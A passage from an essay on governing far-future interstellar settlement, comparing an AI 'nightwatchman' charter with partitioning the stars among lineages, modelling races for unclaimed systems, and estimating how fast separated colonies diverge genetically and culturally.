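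Awarding S to the first arrival avoids this difficulty, since everyone agrees on the order of two events in the same place, but it rewards speed. If B's probe had flown at nine tenths of light speed, it would have reached S in year 16, four years ahead of A's. Flying that fast takes about eight times as much energy per kilogram of probe, not counting the energy needed to slow down. A first-launch rule would not reward speed, but it would encourage lineages to launch something, however crude, as soon as they can. A lottery with one ticket for each lineage would reward neither fast probes nor early launches.

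The problem is harder if the charter protects property but has no rule for acquiring an empty system, because even two nightwatchmen with no stake in S would need a way to decide who gets it. Neyman suggests that an AI could fill gaps in its instructions by simulating a panel of people and adopting the agreement they would reach, or by working out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. If both nightwatchmen used the same method and evidence, and had not changed since leaving home, they should reach the same answer.

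Two thick stewards would probably argue. A's steward has been building at S for five years by the time B's arrives, and it loses nothing by delay. B's steward can give up, fight from a weaker position, or wait decades for instructions that may not help. Without a rule, S in practice goes to whoever gets there first, and lineages that foresee this will race.

The charter's writers could instead freeze all building at S until the two sides agree, but they might never agree. A commenter on Neyman's proposal points out that bargaining depends on what each side gets if talks fail. On Earth, people could fall back on existing property without war, but unclaimed space has no comparable starting point. The writers would have to set one, and their choice would decide part of the dispute in advance. If S stays empty by default, A can refuse every offer and still keep B from raising children there.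 If the default is an equal split, B is guaranteed room for its nurseries.

They might prefer to assign S before anyone leaves the solar system. Neyman is wary of such early claims and imagines a treaty in 1700 that gave England all of the Milky Way beyond Earth in exchange for parts of Canada. The signatories could not speak for later generations and would not have understood what they were trading. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, the *AI 2040* supplement suggests releasing a tenth of space resources now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium, which would leave later generations something to decide. Another of Neyman's commenters sees no need to restrict early claims, because later powers would ignore absurd ones. Spain and Portugal divided the lands beyond Europe between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, and most other countries ignored the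 treaty. But a nightwatchman that reliably enforces property would remove that safeguard, making foolish early claims far more dangerous.

### Lock-in, surveillance and a condition

Forethought accepts that sending out the nightwatchmen would itself be lock-in. A charter that is too broad or too hard to change may prevent moral progress, but if it is too narrow or too easy to change, people will find ways around it or rewrite it for their own ends. Forethought argues that its design may be close to the least lock-in that still avoids catastrophe. This argument is more persuasive for the ban on destroying the universe than for the protection of property, because protecting property also makes permanent whatever division of the stars people start with. Neyman notes that a charter naming the United States and China would preserve their importance even if hardly anyone lived there later, just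 as an old treaty might still give the Vatican great power today. Giving A and B special votes could likewise preserve their importance once there were a thousand other lineages. Identical nightwatchmen might also all have the same dangerous fault.

Of the objections to a nightwatchman, surveillance is the one colonists would feel most directly. A nightwatchman has to detect superweapons, spacecraft under construction and attempts to blind it, and Forethought thinks it might have to watch every large industrial facility in the system. Some people would think this made their future worse even if the nightwatchman never intervened. Forethought would vary the scrutiny with the stakes. The nightwatchman could check taxes loosely, because a few people dodging a tax would do little harm, but it would have to watch for vacuum decay extremely thoroughly.

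Unlike a human inspector, an AI could also have its memory erased after each search, leaving only a report on the one subject it was looking for, as a commenter on Neyman's proposal suggests. Another commenter replies that people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to search only for weapons, and that even an honest promise sets a precedent that later authorities will want to use for other purposes. Erasing the AI's memory addresses the worry about leaks, but not the second commenter's worry about who decides what the inspector looks for.

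Forethought would trust no present government with such power, and says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow charter. It expects people will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits of this kind. But a proof needs a precise statement of what the AI may do, and some prohibitions are easier to state precisely than others. A ban on experiments above a certain energy can specify a number, while a ban on astronomical suffering requires the nightwatchman to judge which beings suffer and how much. The more it has to judge, the less a proof about its limits can guarantee. A charter confined to dangerous physics would therefore come much closer to meeting Forethought's condition than one that also protected people from their own lineage.

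## The case for dividing resources and letting each lineage rule itself

A partition spares the enforcer most of that judging. If A and B each own their stars outright, each can raise its children in its own way without having to persuade the other or a steward. Whoever divides the stars must decide how much each lineage gets, but not which has better values.

### Room for more than one utopia

Nozick, whose minimal state is the basis for the nightwatchman, also gave the best-known argument for this kind of arrangement. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he doubts that one kind of life could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. Instead of an ideal society, he therefore proposes a framework in which people form communities on any terms they like, including very strict ones, but no community may impose its vision on another. Members can leave, so a community that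 treats them badly shrinks, and people learn which ways of living they want by trying them.

Such communities would get in each other's way on Earth, but mostly not at interstellar distances. However, distance also makes it much harder to leave. Someone who wants to move from B to A would have to travel for 200 years at a tenth of light speed. A mind running on a computer could travel as a signal in 20 years, if B let it go. Dividing the stars among colonies would therefore keep the variety in Nozick's framework but remove most of the pressure on communities to treat their members well.

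The same disagreement came up in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*. One commenter doubted that giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics was a good idea. A defender of the scenario replied that the most obvious alternative was an all-out contest for the whole future, and that after the wars of religion, agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most other deals people had tried. Another participant proposed coherent extrapolated volition instead. The defender had some sympathy for this, but wanted a plan that a fairly smart reader could recognize as fair after reading one paragraph, and did not know of a paragraph that would do this for extrapolated volition. Dividing the stars is much easier to explain, which matters if peoples who distrust each other have to agree to it.

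The historical record is more mixed than the defender's reply suggests. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their own territory, and let subjects who disagreed sell their property and leave. It mostly kept the peace for about sixty years. But it made no provision for Calvinists, who became numerous later, and the two sides never agreed on what should happen to church lands when a bishop converted. Both problems contributed to the Thirty Years' War. A partition among lineages could likewise fail because it made no provision for peoples who emerged after the founders signed it, or because it left the status of some territory unclear.

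### Whether there is such a thing as enough

The argument for partition assumes that each lineage can have enough resources. That depends on how much a lineage gains from each additional star.

Suppose A and B could fight over all the stars instead of dividing them, and each had an even chance of winning everything. Let the whole be worth 1 to a lineage and a share s be worth sᵃ. If a = 1, value is proportional to quantity. If a = ½, gains diminish, so a quarter of the stars is worth half as much as all of them. A lineage prefers a certain share to the fight when sᵃ is greater than ½, which means

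s > (½)^(1/a).

With a = ½, each side prefers any share above a quarter to fighting. A and B together need only half the stars, so they can bargain over the other half. With a = 1, each needs half, which leaves nothing to bargain over unless war would be destructive. If war would destroy a tenth of everything, each would accept 45%, leaving a tenth to bargain over. Partition is still possible between peoples who value resources in proportion to the amount, but they have much less room for error in judging who would win.

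Unequal shares also matter more to lineages with a higher a. A lineage with 1% of the stars gets a tenth of the value it would get from all of them if a = ½, but only a hundredth if a = 1.

Only some human wants seem to have diminishing returns. A second mansion adds less than the first. But critics of *AI 2040*'s epilogue, which describes how people divide the universe, argue that length of life is different. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long as a neighbour with a single galaxy could. The physics is roughly right, but it doesn't settle how much people would want the extra time. Someone with a trillion years ahead may not care much about another trillion. A lineage that wants as many happy lives as possible would care, and no share short of everything would satisfy it.

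Moral disapproval is another problem for dividing resources. Suppose A believes that each star B fills with its nurseries does more harm than a star of A's own does good. A would then rather nobody settled the stars than split them evenly, and offering A more room would help only if it left B with less.

### What each rule of division rewards

Suppose A and B each begin with a million people and an equal share. The table gives B's share after 500 years if only B tries to gain from the rule.

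| Rule | What B does | B's share after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head | Doubles its population every 50 years | 99.9% |
| Equal shares per lineage | Splits into nine lineages | 90% |
| First come, first served | Builds faster ships | Half, plus every free system it reaches first |
| Shares fixed at departure | Nothing it does helps | 50% |

Equal shares per head seem the fairest, since every person counts the same, but they let a lineage claim more of the total by growing. Suppose A and B each start with one million people, and B doubles ten times while A stays the same size. B then has 1,024 million people, and each person's share, in B as in A, falls to about 1/500 of what it was. Growth benefits only a lineage or ruler that wants territory or more people of its own kind. A can keep its half by growing equally fast, but then everyone's share falls to about a thousandth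 of the original.

Minds that can copy themselves make this worse, because they could double in days instead of decades. One suggested fix is to count all the copies of a person as one claimant and to treat forcing one's values on other offspring as a violation of their rights. Counting copies together works when they are fresh, but two copies that have lived apart for a century may have become different people. The rule about offspring brings back the dispute over B's nurseries, because B's children are not copies but grow up wanting what their parents designed them to want. Someone would have to judge how independent a child must be to count, and a partition was supposed to avoid that sort of question.

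If every lineage gets an equal share, lineages no longer gain by having large families, but they do gain by splitting. The Soviet Union exploited a similar rule in 1945, when it obtained separate seats at the United Nations for Ukraine and Byelorussia, which gave it three votes in the General Assembly. B could send small groups to eight more stars and claim a full share for each. If A did the same, both would be back at half, but there would be eighteen lineages instead of two. A minimum population would make splitting harder, but it would also deny a share to small groups that genuinely want to live differently.

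If the founders fix the shares at departure, no lineage can gain more afterwards by having more children or by splitting. People would instead compete for a good position before departure. Lineages that appear later face a larger problem. If every lineage splits in two every 500 years and divides its holdings equally, a lineage founded at the tenth split has 1/1,024 of the original share. Parent lineages may also give new ones less than half. A group in B that wanted to raise children as A does would have no claim to resources, and would have to ask for a star from the people it was trying to leave. The founders could keep a reserve for such groups, but they would need a rule for handing it out, and a reserve that went to new lineages would again reward splitting.

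### Races for unclaimed systems

A first-come, first-served rule needs no census and no definition of a lineage, and it tends to give stars to people who intend to use them. But it also gives rival colonies a reason to spend almost any amount of energy on speed. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram and gets it to S about 33 days sooner, a gain that a colony with no rival would never bother to pursue.

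A contest model by the economist Gordon Tullock gives an idea of the waste. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If S is worth V, A spends x and B spends y, then A can expect to gain

Vx/(x + y) − x.

A should keep spending until the last unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If B does the same, each spends V/4, so together they spend half of what S is worth. With n equal rivals, they waste (n − 1)/n of its value, or 90% for ten rivals.

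Hanson's *Burning the cosmic commons* (1998) examines how such races change the racers over a long time. If no ship can travel faster than light, the colonies at the frontier will increasingly be descended from those that spread most effectively, whatever their founders wanted. Hanson uses this selection effect to predict which systems colonists stop at, how long they stay, how many probes they send on, and how fast those probes travel. Forethought worries that such races would favour "locust" values, which centre only on acquiring and consuming resources.

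Carl Shulman replied on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium with a story of two civilisations that start expanding from neighbouring places at about the same time. The Locusts care only about spreading, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they can put off creating those lives until they have reached the farthest accessible galaxies.

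A Eudaimonian probe needs only an additional instruction for this. It already carries a huge amount of data for navigation and manufacturing, so the instruction might add a billionth to its memory and slow it by a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by about a hundredth of a light-year, much less than the differences that chance would produce. In an infinite universe even this handicap would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of space limits how far anyone can get. Error-correcting codes can also keep the instruction intact over journeys long enough for a living species to evolve into something else.

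In the comments, Hanson agreed that a patient civilisation could first compete as hard as everyone else and then keep a large fraction of the unburned resources, but he said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Shulman's argument about how much territory each lineage would get is convincing, provided that a lineage can hold what it has taken. It is less reassuring about waste, because the Eudaimonians keep up only by burning resources as the Locusts do for as long as this wins them more territory. Shulman expects the burning to decline as the accessible universe fills up, but A and B would still have spent much of S on reaching it. Waiting is also easier for probes than for settlers. If A's people live near the frontier, they would have to give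 up their music until the race ended.

In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper defending markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib view first come, first served much more favorably. They respond to the philosopher William MacAskill's warning that whoever grabs resources in space first may hold them indefinitely. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. They argue that trade moves resources to those who can use them best, hoarders risk being left behind when someone invents a substitute, and governments can break up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib think clear, individual, medium-sized holdings tend to work best, even if the first to arrive gets them, because common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to use and very small holdings make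 it expensive to assemble anything large.

These corrections should work well inside one star system, but they are weaker between lineages. After a partition, there may be no government above A and B that could break up a monopoly, substitutes for matter and energy are hard to imagine, and the reply to an offer to buy a star takes decades to arrive.

Races may also start long before anyone leaves for another star. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate the Moon and other celestial bodies. But Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, reports that on 3 November the White House declared the solar system open to a permanent presence by American citizens. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss the advantages of moving first, such as access to scarce orbital slots and to material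 that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. They also consider whether the United States could use its lead to lock rivals out of space. A country that did so could have most of the industry that would build the first interstellar probes.

### The AI 2040 distribution

In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, people receive broadly distributed claims on space and can sell them. A commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that each person would get, in expectation, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way, so each share would amount to about two large galaxies.

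Two galaxies might be cheap. The world's assets in early 2026 were worth about $500 trillion. If all the galaxies together were worth as much, each would cost $25,000. One rough estimate puts the lower limit at 1% of this, or $250, because a later government would probably call cheaper sales unfair and reverse them. A billion dollars would buy 40,000 galaxies at the higher price and 4 million at the lower.

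The same commenter doubts that many people would sell, or that there would be enough money on Earth to buy most of them out. The commenter is right about the money at the higher price, since buyers would need all the wealth in the world, but at the lower price they would need only a hundredth of it. So whether ownership becomes concentrated depends on how little ordinary holders would accept. Critics of the epilogue point to Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and a few people controlled much of the economy within a decade. But many of those Russians badly needed cash, whereas in *AI 2040*, according to Astral Codex Ten, everyone receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035. With that income, nobody would have to sell a galaxy to buy food, though some people might sell one without much thought.

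Ownership could also become more concentrated after the first sales. *Dos Capital* sets out the assumptions behind Patel and Trammell's argument that a few investors could end up owning galaxies. Governments must redistribute little, humans must keep investing sensibly in a world of much smarter minds, and everyone must respect private property forever and at any scale. *On Owning Galaxies* disputes the last assumption and treats the idea that company shares will one day buy moons and galaxies as a failure of imagination. A steward that enforces property titles answers this objection, but it also supplies one of the conditions under which inequality grows without limit.

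Critics have proposed making the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, pledge them for a loan or lease them for a thousand years. The law already forbids people to sell their organs or themselves. The *AI 2040* supplement suggests a milder rule, a waiting period before people may sell, which it describes as somewhat paternalistic. A complete ban would prevent the Russian outcome, but it would also block harmless exchanges, such as a swap that benefits both sides because A owns a star next to B and B owns one next to A. A rule could permit swaps of roughly equal amounts of matter and energy and still forbid anyone to sell their entire share.

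Releasing space in stages addresses a different problem, the risk that the first division may be a mistake. The supplement's plan to release a tenth at a time lets people correct the rules between rounds. A critic's version would divide the first 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell for later. If stars were spread evenly, the second shell would hold seven times as many as the region inside it, so most decisions would remain open.

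Releasing resources in stages brings back the incentives of whatever rule divides the later rounds. If each round were divided by population and B's population doubled every 50 years, B would get half of the first tenth, 80% of the second after a century, and all but about a millionth of the third after a millennium. Long waits would also lose resources. If each release came ten times later than the one before, the tenth would come in ten billion years, and by then the expansion of space would have carried many galaxies out of reach.

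Another worry is that if governments divide space among themselves, perhaps in proportion to population, an autocracy could get a permanent share. One critic fears that a dictator might then have arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² future people. Dictators on Earth have died, lost wars and faced revolts. A ruler who no longer aged, and whose borders a steward protected, might face only revolt, which an obedient AI could suppress. Giving the shares to individuals would help only if they could take their shares elsewhere, because a government that controls its people can control what they own, even if the law says they may not sell it.

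Defenders can reply that refusing an autocracy any share might mean fighting it, or having no agreement while countries race to build superintelligence. This is a serious reason to make some deal, but it does not show that the shares must be permanent or unconditional.

### What a steward still has to do

After a partition, A and B could each have a steward to defend their own stars. If territory is much easier to hold than to take, that may be enough to protect those stars. But nobody would defend S. Because it belongs to neither colony, B could take it without attacking anyone, and A would find out only afterwards. The more space the founders leave for later generations, the more territory needs a guard that works for none of the claimants.

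The boundaries also need upkeep, because stars move. A star that drifts at 20 kilometres a second relative to its neighbours covers a light-year in about 15,000 years, and in 150,000 years it covers the 10 light-years between S and either colony. If the treaty divides space by region, stars will drift from one owner's region into another's. If it divides by star, the owners keep their stars, but their holdings may become intermingled, and someone still has to decide who owns the comets and planets that drift between the stars. The same record-keeper would have to track swaps, inheritances and the division of a lineage's holdings when it splits.

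This guard would have fewer duties than Forethought's nightwatchman, and it might not have to live among the people it restrains. Stewards at S and other unclaimed systems could turn ships away on arrival without inspecting anyone's factories or nurseries. This would remove much of the surveillance, but a steward with the resources of one empty system would face the full industry of a settled one. Forethought has its nightwatchmen travel with the colonists partly to avoid such a contest, and it rejects the idea that colonists should govern themselves entirely.

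Like the nightwatchmen at S, this guard would need a rule for deciding who gets the system. If the rule favours new lineages, the guard must also know what counts as one, for example whether the people who left B last century are a new lineage or still part of B.

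## How far and how fast separated lineages diverge

People who left B a century ago would have almost the same genes as those who stayed, unless someone had engineered them, but their customs might already differ a good deal. Genes and customs change by different processes and at very different speeds, so when one lineage becomes two depends on whether the rules define a lineage by genes or by customs.

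### Genes

A colony begins to differ genetically as soon as it leaves, because its founders carry only a sample of the genes at home. Some variants go missing and some rare ones become common, which biologists call a founder effect. A group of k founders loses about 1/(2k) of the original genetic diversity, which is 5% for 10 founders and 0.5% for 100. Smith (2013), in *Biological Evolution in Interstellar Human Migration*, proposes sending 12,000 to 18,000 people, enough to survive epidemics and technical failures as well as inbreeding. By the same estimate, a group that size would lose less than 0.005% of the original diversity.

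The losses add up if settlement spreads from star to star, because each colony draws its founders from the one before. Twenty steps with 100 founders each would remove about a tenth of the original genetic diversity. Something similar probably happened on Earth. Tassi, Ghirotto and colleagues (2015), in *Early modern human dispersal from Africa*, note that genetic diversity falls with distance from Africa and attribute this to a series of founder effects.

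After the founding, chance continues to change the gene pool. Some people have more children than others by luck, so each variant becomes slightly more or less common in every generation. This is genetic drift, and it is faster in small populations. Geneticists measure the result with FST, the share of genetic variation that lies between populations instead of within them. If two populations exchange no migrants and only drift acts on them, then after t generations

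FST = 1 − e^(−t/2N),

where N is the effective population size, roughly the number of people who breed. With N = 5,000 and 25-year generations, FST reaches 0.12 after about 1,280 generations, or 32,000 years.

Populations from different continents on Earth differ by about this much. *Estimating and interpreting FST* puts the figure at 0.106 between Europeans and East Asians, and at 0.139 between West Africans and Europeans. The real populations took longer to diverge this far because larger populations drift more slowly. Tassi and colleagues estimate that the ancestors of Europeans and East Africans separated 65,000 to 70,000 years ago. People from all these populations can still have children together, and nearly nine tenths of human genetic variation lies within populations, so drift at this rate would not soon turn A and B into separate species.

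Migrants limit the effect of drift. The geneticist Sewall Wright showed in 1931 that the two eventually balance near

FST = 1/(1 + 4Nm),

where m is the fraction of the population that arrives from elsewhere in each generation, so that Nm is the number of migrants. One migrant per generation holds FST near 0.2 and ten hold it near 0.02, while one every ten generations lets it rise to about 0.7. The size of the population makes no difference, because a single migrant is a smaller part of a large population but has less drift to offset. For A and B, one migrant per generation would mean a ship with eight people in each direction every 200 years.

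Wright's result gives the final level of FST but not how long two colonies take to reach it. Whitlock and McCauley (1999) list its assumptions in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, including infinitely many populations of equal size, no selection, and migrants equally likely to come from anywhere. By their formula, populations of 5,000 that exchange one migrant per generation need about 35,000 years to get halfway to that level. According to *Intergenic DNA sequences from the human X chromosome*, populations with a common origin can keep diverging slowly even with 3.3 migrants per generation.

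Selection can be much faster than drift. It acts on a variant that affects how many children its carriers have. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 ancient people and found 479 places in the genome where selection had made a variant steadily more or less common. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from about 0% to about 20% in 4,000 years, apparently because it helped against some infection. Over the same period, drift in a population of 5,000 would typically change the frequency of a variant that started at 1% by only about one percentage point.

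A few migrants would not prevent the colonies from adapting to different worlds. The typical advantage Akbari and colleagues measured was about 0.9% per generation, whereas one migrant in a population of 5,000 replaces only 0.02% of its genes. The eight people on the ship could keep A and B from drifting far apart without stopping that adaptation.

In Rice Magazine's *Biologist Scott Solomon on "Becoming Martian"*, Solomon, whose book *Becoming Martian* came out in 2026, suggests that people on Mars might evolve to be shorter, as island animals often do. Brittle bones could make childbirth so dangerous that Caesareans become normal, and babies' heads could then evolve to be larger, since they would no longer have to fit through the birth canal.

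Solomon estimates, according to longform.social, that isolation, selection and diverging immune systems could make Martians and Earth's people effectively incompatible after ten or more generations, or roughly 250 years. This estimate depends on selection and immunity, because drift would contribute almost nothing (an FST of only about 0.001). According to the blog Amphibian Adventures (2013), a new human species is unlikely to emerge in less than a few thousand years. Both estimates could be right, since two peoples might carry germs that are dangerous to each other and still have children together.

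Genetic engineering could be faster than all of this. If B gives every child a new gene, the gene goes from 0% to 100% of births at once, and within a lifetime almost everyone has it. Centauri Dreams' *Aspects of Interstellar Transhumanism* (2020) predicts that deliberate changes will be slow, because people would first have to study them thoroughly in the Solar System. Cautious engineers might well work that way, but a colony could move much faster if it had a superintelligent steward willing to help or if it did not mind the risks.

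The same technology could replace migrants. A human genome holds about 6 billion bits, so a transmitter sending a million bits a second could send one in under two hours. The signal would get from A to B in 20 years, a tenth of the time a ship needs. If B could build the DNA and someone there wanted to raise the child, the child would bring A's genes into B's population, as a migrant would. Stored eggs and sperm from Earth, which Amphibian Adventures suggests carrying, would instead make every colony genetically more like the population its founders left. In both cases the child would grow up in the colony, speak its language and learn its customs, whereas a migrant would bring ideas as well as genes from home.

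### Languages and customs

Smith points out that people adapt to new places mostly by changing their behaviour and technology, and only slightly by changing their bodies. Behaviour and technology can change in much less than a generation, so culture should diverge long before genes do.

In the 1950s the linguist Morris Swadesh tried to measure how fast languages diverge. He proposed that a language keeps about 86% of a list of 100 basic words, such as those for "water" and "hand", over a thousand years. Two languages that change independently would share about 74% of the list after 1,000 years (0.86²) and about 5% after 10,000 years, which is hard to distinguish from chance resemblance.

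The rate turned out to vary. Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt showed in 1962 that Icelandic had replaced only about 4% of such words per thousand years and literary Norwegian about 20%, although both descend from Old Norse. Icelandic was more isolated, while Norwegian borrowed heavily from neighbouring languages. An isolated colony that reads its ancestors' books might therefore keep its language for a long time. But Quentin Atkinson and colleagues attributed 10% to 33% of the vocabulary differences within several large language families to bursts of change when languages split. A colony's speech might therefore change fastest just after its founding.

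The settlement of the Pacific is a better guide to how customs diverge than anything on a continent, because Polynesians settled islands that were often too far apart for regular visits. When the Tahitian-speaking priest Tupaia reached New Zealand with James Cook in 1769, he could talk with the Māori, although his ancestors and theirs had lived apart for about five centuries.

Customs sometimes changed more than speech. The Moriori, whose ancestors had moved from New Zealand to the Chatham Islands around 1500, gave up warfare. When Māori invaders landed in 1835, the Moriori debated whether to fight and decided to keep their law against killing. The invaders killed many of them and enslaved the rest. The two peoples had common ancestors and similar languages, but in a little over three centuries they had adopted opposite rules about violence.

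Four decades of division produced a smaller difference in Germany. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that, after reunification, East Germans wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did, and estimated that the gap would take one or two generations to close. Most East Germans had been able to watch West German television while the country was divided. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that it made viewers more satisfied with the East German regime, apparently because they watched it mainly for entertainment.

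Broadcasts between stars would probably have similar limits. They can preserve technical standards or a sacred text if audiences want to keep them unchanged, but they cannot make audiences imitate what they see. The Quran has helped preserve a common written Arabic for some 1,300 years, but people from Morocco and Iraq may struggle to understand each other's everyday speech. Even two-way contact does not guarantee agreement. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys conducted in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, a period when long-distance communication became almost free, and found that values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression.

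### Minds that think faster

If some settlers are minds running on computers, they may think much faster than human brains, which would make every delay seem longer to them. At 1,000 times human speed, a message from A to B would seem to take 20,000 years. At a million times human speed, the roughly eight hours a signal needs to travel from one side of Neptune's orbit to the other would feel like about 950 years, so even one star system could hold many peoples that were practically isolated from each other.

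If culture changes at a fixed rate per year of experience, two populations running at 1,000 times human speed would go through 10,000 years of change in ten calendar years. At Swadesh's rate, they would then share only 5% of their basic words if they had no contact.

This probably overstates the effect. Some cultural change happens because the old die and the young replace them, which need not happen among minds that can live indefinitely. Other changes follow from outside events, such as the arrival of a probe, and thinking faster would not make these more frequent. Minds could also choose to slow down. At a thousandth of human speed, the 20 years between A and B would feel like a week, and lineages that wanted to remain one people could agree to live at that pace. But anyone who kept thinking quickly would have an advantage over them, so they might need a steward to enforce the agreement.

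### The case against divergence

When Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519, their ancestors and those of the Aztecs had been apart for well over 15,000 years. Yet the soldiers found kings, priests, markets and taxes, because similar bodies and problems had led to similar institutions. Smith also mentions that most cultures in a large ethnographic database at Yale forbid marriage between siblings. Lineages that kept human bodies and minds would probably keep much of this common ground, but a lineage that redesigned its feelings might not.

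Contact can also reverse earlier divergence. *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity in human mobility patterns in Holocene Southwest Asia* compares 417 ancient and 23 modern people and shows that the region's populations became genetically more alike over roughly the last ten thousand years. This happened because people moved and had children together, which is much harder between stars than between neighbouring valleys.

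A simple model shows how much contact two cultures would need to stay similar. Suppose each culture changes at random, with variance s² per year. After t years without contact, the difference between them has variance 2s²t. If contact closes a fraction k of the difference each year, the variance instead levels off near s²/k, the amount that isolation would produce in 1/(2k) years. Contact that closes 1% of the gap a year therefore keeps two cultures about as close as 50 years of isolation would leave them, and 0.1% keeps them as close as 500 years would. The light delay changes this little when contact closes the gap so slowly. Whether people want to become like their neighbours matters more. If people in one culture define themselves by not being like the other, k could be negative, and contact would drive the two apart.

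Some philosophers expect agreement for another reason. If there is a correct morality and careful reflection leads to it, lineages with very different customs could end up with the same values, much as mathematicians in different countries accept the same theorems. But every lineage would have to be able to find that morality, look for it, and act on it, and nobody has a test for moral claims comparable to checking a proof. As Forethought argues, people who start from different intuitions may still disagree after flawless reflection. The people of B would reflect with minds that their parents had designed to approve of assigned roles, so their approval would be weak evidence that the roles are right.

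History does not settle whether separated lineages would reach the same values through reflection. Slavery was once legal in most large societies, and almost every country now bans it. But the bans spread through campaigns, treaties and the British navy, so they do not show that isolated peoples would have reached the same conclusion. Reflection may also take longer to bring lineages together than they take to diverge. A lineage that used AI to freeze its values early would keep whatever values it held at the time.

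Full agreement may not be necessary, however. A and B could keep disagreeing about children and still agree never to risk vacuum decay. Separated lineages are much more likely to converge on a few rules against destroying each other than on how to live, and a thin charter requires agreement only on those rules.

### Difference without conflict

Whether a steward will face a conflict between two lineages depends on the few wishes that cannot both be met, such as competing claims to S or A's wish that B change how it raises children. FST and shared vocabulary are therefore poor predictors of conflict. Lineages that differ in almost everything can get along, since a people redesigned to live on cold, airless moons might have no interest in A's warm planet. Nearly identical lineages can quarrel because they want the same planet for the same purpose.

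Even so, more lineages mean more chances of conflict. A thousand lineages form about 500,000 pairs. If one pair in a thousand had incompatible wishes, that would be about 500 pairs. Most would be too far apart to compete for a star, but they could object to each other's conduct.

Difference may also cause conflict by making it hard for lineages to recognise each other as people. An essay reposted by Hot Air (2018) predicts that species in space will find each other's motives and languages increasingly hard to understand, and that some may wonder whether the others are conscious. A lineage that thought its neighbours felt nothing would see little reason to spare them or keep promises to them. Stewards could help by translating and by sharing any evidence they had that the other lineages were conscious.

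### After 100, 10,000 and a million years

The table gives the divergence to expect from drift alone and from ordinary language change, with no migrants, selection, engineering or faster minds.

| Years apart | FST from drift, with N = 5,000 | Basic words in common, at Swadesh's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0004 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | None |

After 100 years, most lineages would still understand each other. A single arbiter could judge them all by one idea of what is good for people, and outdated information would be a bigger problem for it than unfamiliar values. Local stewards could read the charter much as its writers meant it. Under a partition, the founders could roughly predict what their grandchildren would want to do with their shares. The exceptions would be colonies like B that engineered their children from the start, and populations of fast minds.

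After 10,000 years, nobody would speak the charter's language. An arbiter would have to learn each lineage's way of life from reports, and a single standard of welfare might fit none of them well. Local stewards would know their own people much better, but they would have to decide what "slavery" or "child" meant in a society the charter's writers never imagined. A partition would not depend on shared values, but by then many lineages might be latecomers without a founding share.

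A million years is about three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Without migrants or deliberate effort to stay alike, A and B would probably be different species by then, and a rule that refers to "humans" might leave out one or both. An arbiter could no longer appeal to a common human nature in their disputes. A partition would require the least of them, but each side would have to rely on a treaty with a people whose motives it might not understand. If local stewards had enforced one charter throughout and had not changed as well, they might be the only minds at A and B that still had much in common.

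## Whether copies of a steward stay in agreement

For the stewards at A and B to have anything in common after a million years, each would have to keep its goals while everything around it changed. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

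### Preserving a goal

A written constitution becomes harder to apply as the world changes, because readers can't question its writers. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore store a mind as well as a text, so that later generations could start it up and ask it questions. It could be a human mind copied into software, or an AI that had discussed many borderline cases with the people whose goals it was meant to preserve.

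Keeping the stored data intact is the easiest part. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back, but the computer can store several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. Suppose each copy has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, roughly the rate in ordinary memory, and the computer resets the copies once a day.

| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in a petabyte after a billion years |
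|---|---|
| 1 | About half of all the bits |
| 3 | About 2 million bits |
| 5 | About 0.0001 of a bit |

With five copies, the chance of even one error is about 1 in 10,000. A meteor could destroy all five together, so the steward would also keep backups at distant sites. If each of five sites had a one in a thousand chance of failing on any day, and the steward replaced any failed site within a day, the chance of losing all five at once within a billion years would be about 0.04%. The backups have to be in the same star system to be replaced that quickly. If A lost its last copy, it would wait 40 years for B to answer a request for another.

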